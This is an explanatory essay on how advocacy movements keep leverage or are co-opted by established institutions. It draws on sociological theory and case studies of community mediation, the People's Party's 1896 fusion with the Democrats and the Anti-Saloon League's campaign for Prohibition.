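# How advocacy movements keep independent leverage or are absorbed by established institutions

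## What leverage, independence and absorption mean

An advocacy movement is a loose network of people and organisations that tries to change law, policy or social practice, largely by means outside the ordinary routines of government. *Social Movements in Interaction with Political Parties* (Hutter, Kriesi and Lorenzini, 2019) repeats the sociologist Charles Tilly's distinction between movements, which are challengers seeking access to political decisions, and insiders such as parties, which routinely have that access. The two overlap, since some movements become parties and some parties borrow the methods of movements.

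Advocacy movements usually lack the money to pay staff, the access to find out what officials are about to decide, and the legislative votes to turn a demand into law. Governments, parties, foundations and companies can supply these things and make a movement more effective, but they can also stop supplying them, which gives them power over the movements they support. A movement that refuses this support may keep its aims intact but lack the money or allies to achieve them.

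Leverage is the ability to make an institution act by credibly threatening to withhold or withdraw something it wants. A union has leverage over a factory owner who believes it can call a strike and keep the workers out. Independence is an organisation's ability to set its own aims and criticise its supporters without losing what it needs to survive. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, takes no government money for its research and campaigning, so no government can punish a critical report by cutting a grant. An organisation can easily have independence without leverage, as when a small group funded by its members' dues can say whatever it likes but has nothing that a minister wants.

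Absorption happens when an established institution comes to direct a movement's people, aims or resources, as when a tenants' group takes a city grant and its organisers start asking city hall to approve their campaigns. The term is neutral, because activists who become officials sometimes carry out the programme they campaigned for.

Two narrower terms come from the sociologist William Gamson's classification of outcomes for challengers. In co-optation, challengers gain recognition but not the substance of what they asked for, as when a council seats tenant leaders on an advisory board but keeps raising rents. In preemption, they get some of what they asked for without being recognised. For example, Otto von Bismarck's government introduced health, accident and old-age insurance for German workers in the 1880s, while a law of 1878 banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers.

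### How absorption happens

The American sociologist Philip Selznick did much to establish the term "co-optation" in social science with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 as a federal corporation to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in one of the poorest regions of the country. It had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, and its directors adopted a doctrine of "grass-roots" administration, which meant working through local people and institutions. Selznick found that, in practice, the doctrine covered two arrangements that had little in common.

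Farmers in the valley sat on county associations that helped to run trials of new fertiliser. They shared the work and the responsibility, and made the programme appear to have popular consent, but they did not make the decisions. Selznick called this formal co-optation, the sharing of the appearance of power. The TVA shared actual power with the state agricultural colleges and their ally the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers predominated. In this informal co-optation, the TVA handed the colleges its farm programme and got political protection in return. The agency made substantial concessions to its new partners. It sided with them against rival New Deal farm agencies, including one that served poor tenants, and retreated from its plan to keep wide strips of land around the reservoirs in public ownership.

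So an institution that co-opts outsiders can itself change course. The colleges and the Farm Bureau, which could hurt the TVA in Congress, gained real influence over its policy, while the farmers on the county associations, who could not, got only seats. Only this second, formal kind of sharing matches the narrow sense of co-optation given above. *Power Plays*, a later re-analysis of the TVA's early years, offers a different reading from Selznick's and locates the critical events in New Deal conflicts and plain domination. The distinction between the two kinds of sharing holds under either reading, because it does not depend on why the TVA's directors acted as they did.

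*Political Parties* (1911), by the German sociologist Robert Michels, explains how a movement can grow cautious without anyone outside it doing anything. Michels had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world, and used it as his main example. He argued that a mass party cannot run itself through meetings, so it hires officials. They soon know the rules, the finances and the party press better than ordinary members, who have other jobs and leave the work to them. The officials also come to depend on the organisation for their income and standing. A confrontation that might lead the police to close the party's offices therefore looks to them like a danger to the cause, even though it may threaten only the offices. Michels called this drift towards rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

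In August 1914 the party's deputies voted for the government's war loans. Many readers took this as confirmation of the law, although fear of Russia and popular patriotism also encouraged the deputies to vote that way. The law also has at least one well-documented exception. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office.

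In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further than Michels and argued that it is a mistake for the poor to build organisations at all. They studied the movements of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s, in which they had taken part. Poor people have little money and few votes to bargain with, but they can stop cooperating by striking, refusing to pay rent or filling the jails. They do so in large numbers only at rare moments, and Piven and Cloward argued that this is when governments make concessions. Organisers meanwhile turn to signing up members and cultivating officials, who give them money and meetings because a membership organisation is less disruptive than a riot. When the unrest subsides, the money and meetings stop and the organisation declines.

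Disruption often needs organisation, which is a difficulty for Piven and Cloward's argument. Aldon Morris, in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), traced the protests in the American South to churches, colleges and local associations that had existed for years beforehand. Piven and Cloward's argument holds up better as a claim about timing, that recruiting members while officials are frightened takes effort away from frightening them. Michels would advise a movement to keep watch on its head office, while Piven and Cloward would advise it not to set one up.

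### Community mediation and the courts

*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces how the American community mediation movement was co-opted and divides the process into four stages. In mediation, a neutral third person helps the two sides of a dispute work out their own settlement but cannot impose one. The movement's advocates thought the courts were costly, slow and unresponsive to neighbourhoods' needs. They wanted trained volunteers to handle disputes locally, and they also hoped to advance social justice and give communities control over how they settled conflict.

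In the first stage the challengers organise and the institution decides, for its own reasons, to deal with them. In dispute resolution, the courts' reason was their backlogs. In 1978 the US Department of Justice founded a pilot programme of Neighborhood Justice Centers, as Primm recounts in *The Neighborhood Justice Center Movement*. The Resolution Systems Institute, an American organisation that works on court-connected dispute resolution, traces the field back further, to the civil rights movement of the 1960s and the department's Community Relations Service. Officials were involved early by either account. Activists and court administrators had different reasons for wanting fewer disputes to end up before a judge, but at this stage nobody had to choose between those reasons.

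Next the institution takes over the movement's language and techniques. *Ideological Production* (Harrington and Merry, 1988) describes legal reformers who adopted the vocabulary of community organising. It distinguishes three projects, all called community mediation: delivering a service, transforming society, and helping individuals to grow. Supporters of all three believed in settlement by consent and used the same symbols to express it. Their agreement about method hid a struggle over the reform's purpose and how close it should be to the state. Once a court can describe its own programme in the movement's words, a funder has less reason to prefer the movement's version.

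In the third stage, absorption extends from language to people. Mediators and directors take up roles in the court's system, and their centres' goals shift towards the court's, mainly because of the cases and money involved. *State of Knowledge*, a review of research on the field, cites Hedeen's finding that the vast majority of the cases that community centres mediate come from the courts. It also cites the maxim "form follows funding", meaning that a centre tends to adopt the court's values as the court's share of its budget grows. But according to the Resolution Systems Institute's *How Courts and Community Mediation Work Together*, some courts send cases and pay nothing, which leaves the centre to find money elsewhere for work the court has set.

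In the last stage, legislatures and courts turn one way of doing mediation into the official one by writing standards for programmes and qualifications for mediators. In Florida, statutes and court rules came to govern the mission and structure of court-connected programmes and the credentials of the people who worked in them. Activists who still hold the original aims must then decide whether to work under the rules, contest them or start again outside the official system.

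Coy and Hedeen built the model from a single movement, wrote of "various degrees" of co-optation within it, and offered the stages to other scholars for use in whole or in part. The model describes an order of events, but it does not establish that each stage causes the next or that the centres had a better option. Tomasic (1982), in *Mediation as an Alternative to Adjudication*, had already described the centres' dilemma. A centre that wants many cases needs strong ties to the justice system, while a centre devoted to the community's own conflicts gets few cases and uncertain funding. Tomasic concluded that a true alternative to the courts would have to be independent of them, which by the same reasoning means it would be small and precarious.

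### Exit and voice

A mediation centre could complain to the court at any stage, but it could rarely leave, because most of its cases came from that court. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard analysis of this position in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, party or other organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Objecting takes effort, and managers can ignore it, but they are much less likely to do so if they believe the people objecting may leave.

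A hypothetical example shows how much that belief matters. Suppose a party would lose 100,000 votes if a group of supporters walked out, and 30,000 votes elsewhere if it granted the group's demand. If the party's managers think the chance of a walkout is one in two, their expected loss from refusing is 50,000 votes, so they have reason to concede. If they think it is one in ten, the expected loss is 10,000, so they have reason to refuse. The group is equally large and angry in both cases, but in the second it has lost its exit threat, which is a believable threat to leave an alliance, for example by backing the other party or resuming protest. Political scientists call the extreme case, in which the other party does not want the group's votes at all, electoral capture.

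The same arithmetic shows why Coy and Hedeen's second stage matters so much. Once a court has learned to run mediation itself, it loses less if the community centre withdraws, so even a believable threat to withdraw gives the centre little leverage.

Hirschman's best example is the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts and argued against it. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as dissenters, which eased the doubters' consciences and let everyone else feel that they had heard the other side. Because nobody expected the dissenters to resign, nobody had to take their objections seriously. These officials were co-opted in the narrow sense, even though they had the kind of access most movements want.

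Hirschman thought that exit can weaken voice as well as strengthen it. When leaving is too easy, the members who care most leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Members who have nowhere else to go have every reason to make trouble inside. In 1964 conservative Republicans had no other party to turn to, and they used their energy to win the nomination for Barry Goldwater. Voice without exit is weak for persuading an organisation's leaders, but it may still serve members who are numerous enough to replace them.

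A movement's threats have to be believed, so it has to show that it means them. One way is to protest, which takes participants' time and sometimes puts their safety at risk, and so demonstrates commitment in a way that a letter does not. Hutter and colleagues note that a party may read a strong enough protest as an electoral threat. A movement can also withhold its endorsement. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, point out that contenders whom an elite has co-opted stop looking credible and independent, and so become politically irrelevant. An institution that wants the public to trust its decisions gains little from such a group's endorsement. Holdo (2020), in *Power Games*, infers that elites choose between co-optation and genuine, conditional cooperation according to whether they need legitimacy to reach their goals. A movement can therefore use its endorsement to bargain,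 but only with an institution that knows it lacks sufficient public trust.

### Accusation or finding

Activists often say "co-opted" when they mean "sold out", and scholars have not always kept the two apart. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) reports that some sociologists object to the concept of co-optation because it implies a judgement about who is an authentic activist, using categories that have little to do with how activists experience politics. These sociologists want to keep morality out of the analysis. Guevara Fino disagrees, because blame and responsibility are part of how people experience co-optation, and proposes studying "moral authenticity", the importance that people place on acting as the kind of person they aspire to be. This seems to explain why the accusation hurts, but it does not settle whether the accusation is true. An activist can feel entirely faithful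 to the cause while a funder redirects the movement's agenda, which scholars call movement capture.

The word is also misleading because joining an institution doesn't settle what happens to a movement. Smith Stegen (2008), in *Consciousness or Co-optation*, compared two indigenous movements that had entered official politics and found that participation led to the co-optation of the Australian one but not of the Ecuadorian one. Lima (2020), in *The Institutionalisation of Social Movements*, collects the reasons why outcomes differ. Some movements keep enough countervailing power, meaning resources and organisation that offset the institution's advantages. Others were well organised before they joined, and some learn to put their demands in the language of official procedure without giving them up.

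Lima's own evidence comes from Maracanaú, a medium-sized city in north-eastern Brazil, where housing activists sat on a municipal council alongside officials. In 29 interviews with current and former council members, Lima gauged autonomy by how far they criticised the government and how much influence they thought they had over its decisions. The activists had changed their objectives as well as their methods, and Lima concludes that what they learned on the council may in some cases have helped them to stay autonomous. The evidence is suggestive at best because, as Lima acknowledges, interviewees may try to appear more autonomous than they are.

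To judge whether a movement has been absorbed, we need to look beyond what participants say about themselves and establish whether its aims changed, who changed them, and what the movement received in return. For community mediation, the answers are fairly clear. The aims moved from local control of conflict towards service to the courts. The courts caused much of this change through referrals, money and rules, with help from mediators who wanted cases. In return, the centres got work, some funding and a recognised place in the legal system. This test doesn't settle whether the exchange was a good one, and a reader who never cared for neighbourhood justice may think it was. In Maracanaú the aims changed too, but if the activists revised them after learning how housing policy works, they were not co-opted.

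Who changed the aims is the hardest of these to establish. A funder or a minister rarely orders a movement to drop a demand. More often, the movement's staff guess which demands will cause trouble and leave them out of the next proposal. Minutes and letters sometimes record this. Where they do not, the best evidence is often whether the demand disappeared before or after the money came.

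## The People's Party joins the Democrats in 1896

The farmers who founded the People's Party in 1892 had about a million votes that American politicians wanted, whereas the community mediation centres had little that a court could not replace. In 1896 the party nominated the Democrats' candidate for president, and it never recovered. Historians still disagree about whether the Populists, as the party's members were known, gave up their independence that year or had already lost it.

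### From farmers' alliances to a party

An index of wholesale farm prices fell from 112 in 1870 to 71 in 1890 (Hackney, 1971, *Populism*). Average farm income still rose because the prices of goods farmers bought fell even faster, but small farmers with poor land and large debts fell behind. In the South, many of them got seed and supplies on credit from a local merchant, who took a legal claim on their cotton crop in return.

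From the late 1870s farmers formed alliances to buy supplies and sell crops together. By 1890 the Southern Alliance claimed three million members and the separate Colored Farmers' Alliance claimed 1.2 million. The alliances first tried to work through the existing parties. Southern Democrats won their support in 1890 by promising most of what the alliances wanted, but then disappointed them. Farmers in Kansas ran their own candidates in 1890 and won 91 seats in the state legislature.

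The national party adopted its platform at Omaha, Nebraska, on 4 July 1892. The delegates wanted the government to own the railroads, telegraph and telephone, and to take back land that railroads held beyond their needs. They also called for a graduated income tax and post office savings banks. Their most original proposal was the sub-treasury, a system of federal warehouses where farmers could store crops and borrow against them cheaply instead of selling at harvest, when prices were lowest.

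Free silver was one of many demands in the 1892 platform. Under this policy, the government would turn any silver brought to it into coins, valuing sixteen ounces of silver at one ounce of gold. Silver was worth much less than that on the market, so the policy would have put more money into circulation, raised prices and made debts easier to repay.

The party's first presidential candidate, James Weaver, won about 8.5% of the vote and 22 electoral votes in November 1892. The party had little money and relied on members' dues and subscriptions to reform newspapers. Some delegates walked long distances to its 1896 convention because they could not afford the train. Owners of western silver mines, who stood to profit from silver coinage, paid for much of the wider campaign for it.

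### Why fusion paid

In fusion, two parties nominate the same candidate, whose name appears on the ballot beside each party's name (Ela, 2025, *A Path to Multiparty Democracy*). Fusion was once legal in every state (Berryhill and Gavigan, 2025, *Fusion Voting and a Case Study in Restrictive Two-Party Politics*). A small party could give its votes to an ally in one election and withhold them in the next, while keeping its own name and committees. This gave small parties leverage that they would have lost by merging.

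Kansas shows how well fusion could work. In 1890 the Republican candidate for governor won with 39% of the vote, against 36% for the Populist and 24% for the Democrat. In 1892 the Democrats nominated the Populists' whole state ticket, and the Populist Lorenzo Lewelling became governor with just over half the vote. The two parties ran separately in 1894, and the Republican won with 49%. Rogers (2024), in *Kansas and Fusion Voting*, treats that year as the counter-example, but the Populist's 39% and the Democrat's 9% add up to only 48%, so a joint ticket might have lost too. Rogers, who argues for making fusion legal again, also reports that Kansas voters blamed a Democratic president for the depression and that many Democrats disliked the Populists' support for women's suffrage and prohibition. The parties fused again in 1896 and won the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

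Western Populist leaders who proposed fusion with the Democrats in a presidential election were recommending an arrangement that had won them offices at home. In Kansas, the Populists were the larger partner. But in most of the South, the Democrats ran the state governments and had used fraud and violence to keep the Populists out of power, so many southern members saw fusion as surrender. Southern Populists who wanted an ally looked to the Republicans, as they did in North Carolina.

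### July 1896

The Populists had to choose the date of their convention before they knew what the other parties would do. Many southerners wanted to meet in February and nominate first. Western leaders got the convention postponed until after the Republicans and Democrats had met. They expected both parties to reject free silver and hoped to win over the disappointed silver supporters.

They were right about the Republicans, who came out against free silver in June, prompting a group of western delegates to walk out. But the Democrats, meeting in Chicago in early July, repudiated their own president, Grover Cleveland, who had defended the gold standard. They adopted free silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan, a former congressman from Nebraska who had been friendly with Populists for years. Their platform also called for stricter control of railroads and attacked a Supreme Court decision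 against the income tax.

About 1,400 Populist delegates gathered in St Louis on 22 July. The "fusionists" wanted to nominate Bryan, and the keenest also wanted his running mate, Arthur Sewall, a shipbuilder from Maine with interests in banks and railroads. The "mid-roaders", the more radical wing, wanted a separate Populist ticket. Their name came from "the middle of the road", which meant keeping clear of both old parties.

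Senator Marion Butler of North Carolina proposed a compromise in which the Populists would nominate Bryan but replace Sewall with a southern Populist. The Democratic chairman, James K. Jones, refused to drop Sewall. He had little reason to bargain, because a separate Populist ticket would have divided the silver vote and helped the Republican candidate, William McKinley, whom most Populists wanted even less. Jerry Simpson, a Populist congressman from Kansas, warned that if the convention rejected Bryan, the party would have hardly anyone left by November. The Populists could still threaten to run alone, but Jones could see that many of their voters would not follow them.

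On 23 July the delegates elected a Bryan supporter, Senator William Allen of Nebraska, as chairman by 758 votes to 564. The mid-roaders then won their one important victory, a vote to choose the vice-presidential candidate before the presidential one. If the convention had nominated Bryan first, it might have accepted Sewall in its enthusiasm, or the mid-roaders might have walked out and left the others free to choose him.

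The convention chose its vice-presidential candidate first, and moderates and mid-roaders together nominated Tom Watson, a former congressman from Georgia and the South's best-known opponent of fusion. Watson had stayed at home and said he would refuse a nomination. He accepted by telegram to hold the party together, and later said he had understood that the Democrats would withdraw Sewall. On 25 July the convention nominated Bryan for president by 1,042 votes to 340 for S. F. Norton, a newspaper editor from Illinois. The Democrats kept Sewall, so Bryan went into the election with two running mates.

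Hackney reprints two historians who disagree about whether the delegates were tricked. In C. Vann Woodward's account, the convention's managers rigged it for Bryan. Allen withheld telegrams in which Bryan asked not to be nominated without Sewall, and the hall lost its lights just as the mid-roaders were about to hold a demonstration. Robert Durden answers that a storm had brought down power lines, that the morning newspapers had reported Bryan's wishes, and that Weaver discussed them openly in his nominating speech.

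Durden has the better case on the telegrams, since Woodward also says that the delegates had read about Bryan's request in the papers. The size of the vote also counts against a western plot. Durden cites an estimate that about 600 delegates came from the South and about 750 from everywhere else. Even if every delegate from outside the South voted for Bryan, he must also have had close to 300 southern votes. Whether Jones promised to withdraw Sewall is harder to settle. Durden thinks it very unlikely, since Jones had already refused in public, but Woodward says that a report of the promise spread through the hall and that delegates voted with it in mind.

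### Why the party collapsed

McKinley won in November. The separate Populist ticket of Bryan and Watson polled fewer than 300,000 votes, a million below the party's 1894 total, according to Macmillan's *The People's Party and the Election of 1896*. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because many Populists voted for joint lists that the official returns credit to the Democrats. The decline is clearer in later elections. The party's presidential candidates won about 50,000 votes in 1900, 114,000 in 1904, when Watson ran, and fewer than 30,000 in 1908. The party dissolved soon afterwards.

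Woodward mainly blames the narrowing of the programme to silver. Weaver and the party's chairman, Herman Taubeneck, had been promoting silver as the main issue well before the Democrats adopted it, partly because it made an alliance easier. The convention's platform kept public ownership of the railroads and added public jobs for the unemployed, but it called money the pressing issue, and Bryan was running on the Democrats' platform. Once the Democrats also stood for silver, voters who cared mainly about silver had little reason to stay with the Populists. The Populists' own leaders had made this change before the Democrats offered them anything. Durden defends them by arguing that most members saw silver as the first of several reforms, and that a party split over Bryan would have achieved none of them.

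The late convention further weakened the Populists' bargaining position. If they had nominated a candidate in February, the Democrats would have met in Chicago knowing they faced a rival, and might have offered the vice-presidency to avoid a contest. By late July, the Democrats had filled both places on their ticket. An earlier convention would probably have got the Populists better terms, but it seems unlikely to have kept their voters. Western members who wanted Bryan in July would have wanted him just as much if their party already had a candidate, and would have pressed that candidate to withdraw.

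Laws against fusion did more to prevent the People's Party's recovery than to cause its collapse. Wikisum's *Argersinger. 1980. A place on the ballot*, a summary of the historian Peter Argersinger's study, reports that Republican legislators passed them to stop Democrats from combining with smaller parties. Some of these laws date from the early 1890s and may have added to the pressure to merge. But Kansas did not pass its ban until 1901, after joint tickets had lost in 1898 and 1900. Rogers reports that the fusion vote for governor then fell from 164,000 to 635. The 164,000 included Democrats, who could still vote for their own party, so the drop does not measure how many Populists the law silenced. Protect Democracy's *Fusion voting and a revitalized role for minor parties in presidential elections* notes that only a handful of states still allowed fusion by the early 1920s. In most states,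 a new farmers' party would have had to take votes from its nearest ally or disband.

Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Populist party* (2024) gives rising farm prices as another cause of the party's decline. This fits the wheat states better than the South. Wheat prices rose sharply in 1896 and 1897, but cotton was cheaper in 1898 than in 1896, yet the southern party was collapsing too. Most of the price recovery also came after the convention had made its choice.

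In July 1897, 355 mid-roaders met in Nashville and declared that no convention would ever again bind them to fusion with either old party. They complained that silver alone was too narrow a platform for a national party. *The National at Nashville*, a report in the newspaper Watson founded, lists 80 delegates from Texas and two each from Kansas and Nebraska. By then, most of the western members who might have disagreed had stopped coming.

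The party ended differently in North Carolina, where the mostly white Populists had joined the mostly Black Republicans in 1894 and won the legislature. They redesigned the ballot so that people who couldn't read could use it, and registration rose by more than 80,000. In 1896 they cut the Democrats to 26 of the 120 seats in the lower house. The Democrats won the state back in 1898 with a campaign of racial propaganda, threats, violence and fraud. Two days after the election, armed white men in the port of Wilmington killed Black residents and forced out the elected city government. The Democrats then introduced a literacy test and a poll tax, and ended fusion. Rogers reports that more than 330,000 people in the state voted for president in 1896 and only about 200,000 in 1904.

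The Democrats repressed North Carolina's coalition rather than absorbing it, because they drove its supporters out of politics instead of taking over its aims or its people. The state's Populists had stayed independent of the Democrats in state politics and had won real power, but their opponents destroyed the coalition by force. This counts against the view that independence from the Democrats would have saved the party.

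### Whether Populism failed

Although the party lost, many of its Omaha proposals became law over the next half-century, as W. W. Norton's *The Populist Challenge* observes. Congress created postal savings banks in 1910. Constitutional amendments in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and established the direct election of senators, which the Omaha delegates had endorsed in a separate resolution. A 1916 law made it easier for farmers to borrow against stored crops, a much weaker version of the sub-treasury. But the government never took permanent ownership of the railroads. The Populists also did not get free silver, the reason they had joined the Democrats, and Congress committed the country to gold in 1900.

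It is uncertain how much credit the Populists deserve for the other reforms. Hackney thinks it is impossible to say whether Populism caused the reforms. Few leaders of the later Progressive movement in the Midwest had been Populists, and in Alabama the two movements shared few leaders or followers. Kansas was an exception, where several former Populists were still active in reform after 1900.

The order of events suggests that the People's Party did not have to disband for its demands to become law, which weakens the case for joining the Democrats. The Democrats had already adopted silver and criticised the income tax decision before the Populists endorsed Bryan, partly because the two parties were competing for farmers' votes. Clark Howell, a Georgia Democrat, had reportedly offered to support every plank of the Populist platform to keep people in the Democratic Party. The Populists therefore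 won the concessions on silver and the income tax while they were still a rival. Their endorsement got them no further promises, and it left them with no believable threat to leave if the Democrats changed their minds. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman counts them among the movements that failed to become an anchoring group, one valuable enough to shape a party's long-term priorities.

The later reforms did not depend on the merger either. A Republican Congress created the postal savings banks and sent the income tax amendment to the states. A surviving People's Party could not have passed these laws alone, but it might have influenced their content. The Omaha delegates had wanted the government to issue money without using private banks, but when a Democratic Congress reformed the currency in 1913, it created the Federal Reserve, whose regional branches belong to their member banks.

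## The Anti-Saloon League stays outside both parties, 1893–1933

In 1893, a minister named Howard Hyde Russell founded the Anti-Saloon League in Oberlin, Ohio. Most of its supporters were Protestant churchgoers who blamed saloons for poverty, violence and corrupt politics. Unlike the Populists, who had formed the People's Party a year earlier, the League never ran candidates or merged with a party. In 1919 it won a constitutional amendment banning the liquor trade nationwide, which the country repealed in 1933.

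### One issue and no candidates

Opponents of alcohol, whom Americans called "drys", already had a party of their own. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, peaked at 2.4% of the presidential vote in 1892. National elections were so close that even this small share mattered. Ley and Clayton point out in *Constitutional Choices* that the party's share in both 1884 and 1888 was more than double the gap between the Democrat and the Republican. The Republicans responded by including some friendly words about temperance in their platforms, but had dropped this language by 1900.

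The Prohibition Party's 1892 platform also covered women's suffrage, railroads, tariffs and the money supply, so a voter who hated saloons but disagreed about tariffs had a reason to stay away. The League asked its supporters to agree only about liquor. It backed whichever candidate would vote dry, regardless of his party or whether he drank. It also opposed forming third parties, which led to a long feud with the Prohibition Party.

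Wayne Wheeler joined the League in 1893 as one of its first full-time employees and later ran its campaigns in Ohio and Washington. He told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." The political scientist Peter Odegard called the League's method pressure politics. In single-issue pressure politics, an organisation tries to control how officials vote on one question by rewarding or punishing them at elections, whatever else they stand for.

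Churches supplied the League's voters and most of its money, and neither party could cut off this income. League speakers addressed Sunday congregations and collected pledges of small regular payments. The number of cooperating churches more than doubled between 1905 and 1915, according to Westerville Public Library's *Growing Influence*, a history from the Ohio town where the League had its headquarters.

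The League had one very large donor, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, a Baptist who never drank. Dighe's *Reversal of Fortune* reports that Rockefeller's $2,000 kept the League afloat in 1894 and that he gave another $183,426 between 1900 and 1915, by which time small donations made up most of its income. Only $24,000 of the later sum went to the national League. Most of the rest went to its branches in New York and Ohio, where he had large business interests. In 1914 he gave $10,000 to the Colorado branch during a violent strike at a Rockefeller coal company there, and his son later described the Colorado gifts as an outgrowth of the family's business in the state.

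Rockefeller's money probably affected where the League campaigned more than what it campaigned for. His adviser Starr Murphy told Russell in 1914 that the family had always doubted whether statewide prohibition was the best approach. The family still paid for the Colorado campaign, and then for a national one.

### The arithmetic of a swing bloc

Suppose a candidate leads by 5,400 votes to 4,600, and 500 of the candidate's supporters care about prohibition more than anything else. If they switch to the opponent, the candidate loses by 4,900 to 5,100. If they only stay home, the candidate still wins by 4,900 to 4,600. Each supporter who switches reduces the lead by two votes, because the candidate loses one and the opponent gains one, while each who stays home reduces it by only one. Overturning the 800-vote lead therefore takes 401 supporters switching or 801 staying home.

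Voting for the Prohibition Party had the same effect on the race between the two main candidates as staying home. The League's supporters could have twice that effect by switching to the other major party, but many of them would have to vote for a party they had grown up despising. Switching also gained them nothing unless that party's candidate promised to vote dry.

The method fails in safe seats. If the candidate leads 7,000 to 3,000, the same 500 switchers narrow the result to 6,500 to 3,500, and the candidate can ignore them. The League would need 2,001 switchers to defeat the candidate. Its best hope there is to influence the dominant party's nomination, where fewer people take part and the contest may be closer.

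Voting as a bloc also gives a group no extra weight in a referendum. In an election, 500 voters who care about one issue can decide between two candidates whom everyone else is judging on taxes, railroads and character, but in a yes-or-no vote on alcohol they are just 500 votes out of 10,000. Ohio's legislature let counties vote themselves dry, but Ohio State University's *Ohio Dry Campaign* describes year after year of failed attempts to win a statewide ban. Voters narrowly rejected one in 1917 and approved one in 1918, during the First World War.

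### The defeat of Myron Herrick

By the early 1900s the League had opposed 70 sitting members of the Ohio legislature, nearly half the total, and defeated all of them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*. The legislature then took up a bill to let residential districts in cities vote out their saloons. Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican, threatened a veto and got the bill weakened before he signed it.

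Governor Herrick had won in 1903 by about 114,000 votes, so the League needed roughly 57,000 of his supporters, or one in eight, to switch. It first tried to find a Republican to take the nomination from him, but failed. It then turned to the Democrats, who had nominated John Pattison, a supporter of temperance. Wheeler and his colleagues organised more than 300 rallies against Herrick. Shortly before the election in 1905, Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association urged its members to help Herrick quietly. He sent thousands of photographed copies to churches in time for Sunday.

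Pattison won, but Republicans won every other statewide office. This suggests that many people voted Republican for everything except governor, as the League had asked. Alcohol may not have been their only reason, because George Cox, the party boss of Cincinnati, had forced through Herrick's renomination, and many Republicans were revolting against boss rule that year. But politicians in other states could see that a popular governor had crossed the League and lost in a Republican stronghold. After that, the League could make believable threats without having to defeat many people.

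### The Eighteenth Amendment

Two events in 1913 persuaded the League to seek a national ban. Congress overrode President Taft's veto of a law against bringing alcohol into dry states, with the House of Representatives voting 246 to 95. The new income tax, once a Populist demand, also removed the best argument against prohibition, which was that the government needed the revenue from liquor taxes. Those taxes had supplied as much as 40% of federal revenue.

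The League chose to pursue a constitutional amendment, which needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and then the legislatures of 36 of the 48 states. On 22 December 1914 the House voted for one by 197 to 190, a majority but well short of two-thirds. The League used the vote to help decide whom to support or oppose in 1916, when it spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in 2010 dollars. Wheeler later recalled that the League's leaders knew on election night that the new Congress would pass the amendment. They were in a hurry because Wheeler expected fast-growing cities to send forty more opponents of prohibition, or "wets", to the House after the 1920 census.

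The Senate passed the amendment on 1 August 1917 by 65 to 20. The House followed in December by 282 to 128, only eight votes more than it needed.

| | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Democrats | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Senate Republicans | 29 | 8 | 78% |
| House Democrats | 141 | 64 | 69% |
| House Republicans | 137 | 62 | 69% |

Nebraska became the 36th state to ratify on 16 January 1919, after 394 days. The war helped the drys a great deal. They argued that brewers were wasting grain that soldiers needed, and pointed out that many brewers had German names. Wheeler secretly started a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that had campaigned against prohibition, and the hearings revealed that brewers had been funding the group. According to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), prohibition would probably never have come without the war.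 That seems right about the speed of ratification, but it is less clear about the vote in Congress, since Americans had elected its members five months before the country entered the war.

Because the League campaigned only for prohibition, it could work with almost anyone who shared that goal. The Library of Virginia lists the Ku Klux Klan, the NAACP (a Black civil rights organisation) and leading industrialists among the groups the League was willing to join. But its attacks on Germans and some leaders' remarks about Catholics convinced many urban immigrants that prohibition was aimed at them.

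### Whether the parties wanted the amendment

Ley and Clayton think the League usually gets too much credit for the Prohibition amendment. Democrats and Republicans held almost the same number of House seats in 1917, so either party could have blocked it. Neither did, but neither ever endorsed it in a national platform, although one or both had endorsed the period's other amendments, on the income tax, the direct election of senators and women's suffrage.

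Prohibition divided both parties. The Democrats depended on Catholic immigrants in northern cities, who mostly opposed it, and on Baptists and Methodists in the South, who mostly supported it. Many Republican churchgoers wanted prohibition, while wealthier Republicans in the cities often did not. Whichever side a party took, it would lose supporters it needed. Ley and Clayton argue that the leaders of both parties therefore chose a constitutional amendment to stop the issue from dividing their coalitions. Congress would send the question to the states, and neither party would have to answer for the result.

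This explains why party leaders might have welcomed the amendment, but Ley and Clayton produce little evidence that the leaders planned it. Ley and Clayton also describe the parties as unable to stop the amendment or protect their members from the League, which sounds more like weakness than strategy. The House vote is consistent with both explanations. Nearly identical shares of the two parties voted in favour, as one would expect if members were following opinion in their districts, whether their leaders chose to let them or could not stop them. President Wilson stayed neutral throughout.

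Even if the parties wanted to be rid of the issue, the League had helped make it dangerous to them. Ley and Clayton's argument is more useful for showing how little the League asked of each legislator. A congressman could vote for the amendment, tell dry voters he had kept his promise, and tell wet voters that the decision now belonged to the states. He did not have to stop drinking, raise a tax or leave his party. Some opponents also took comfort in a seven-year deadline for ratification, which they hoped the drys would miss.

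### From votes to enforcement

The amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors". In the Volstead Act of 1919, which Wheeler helped to draft, Congress defined these to include beer and wine, surprising many of the amendment's supporters. From January 1920 the League needed federal agents, local police, prosecutors and juries to act against bootleggers every day, and millions of people to stop buying drink.

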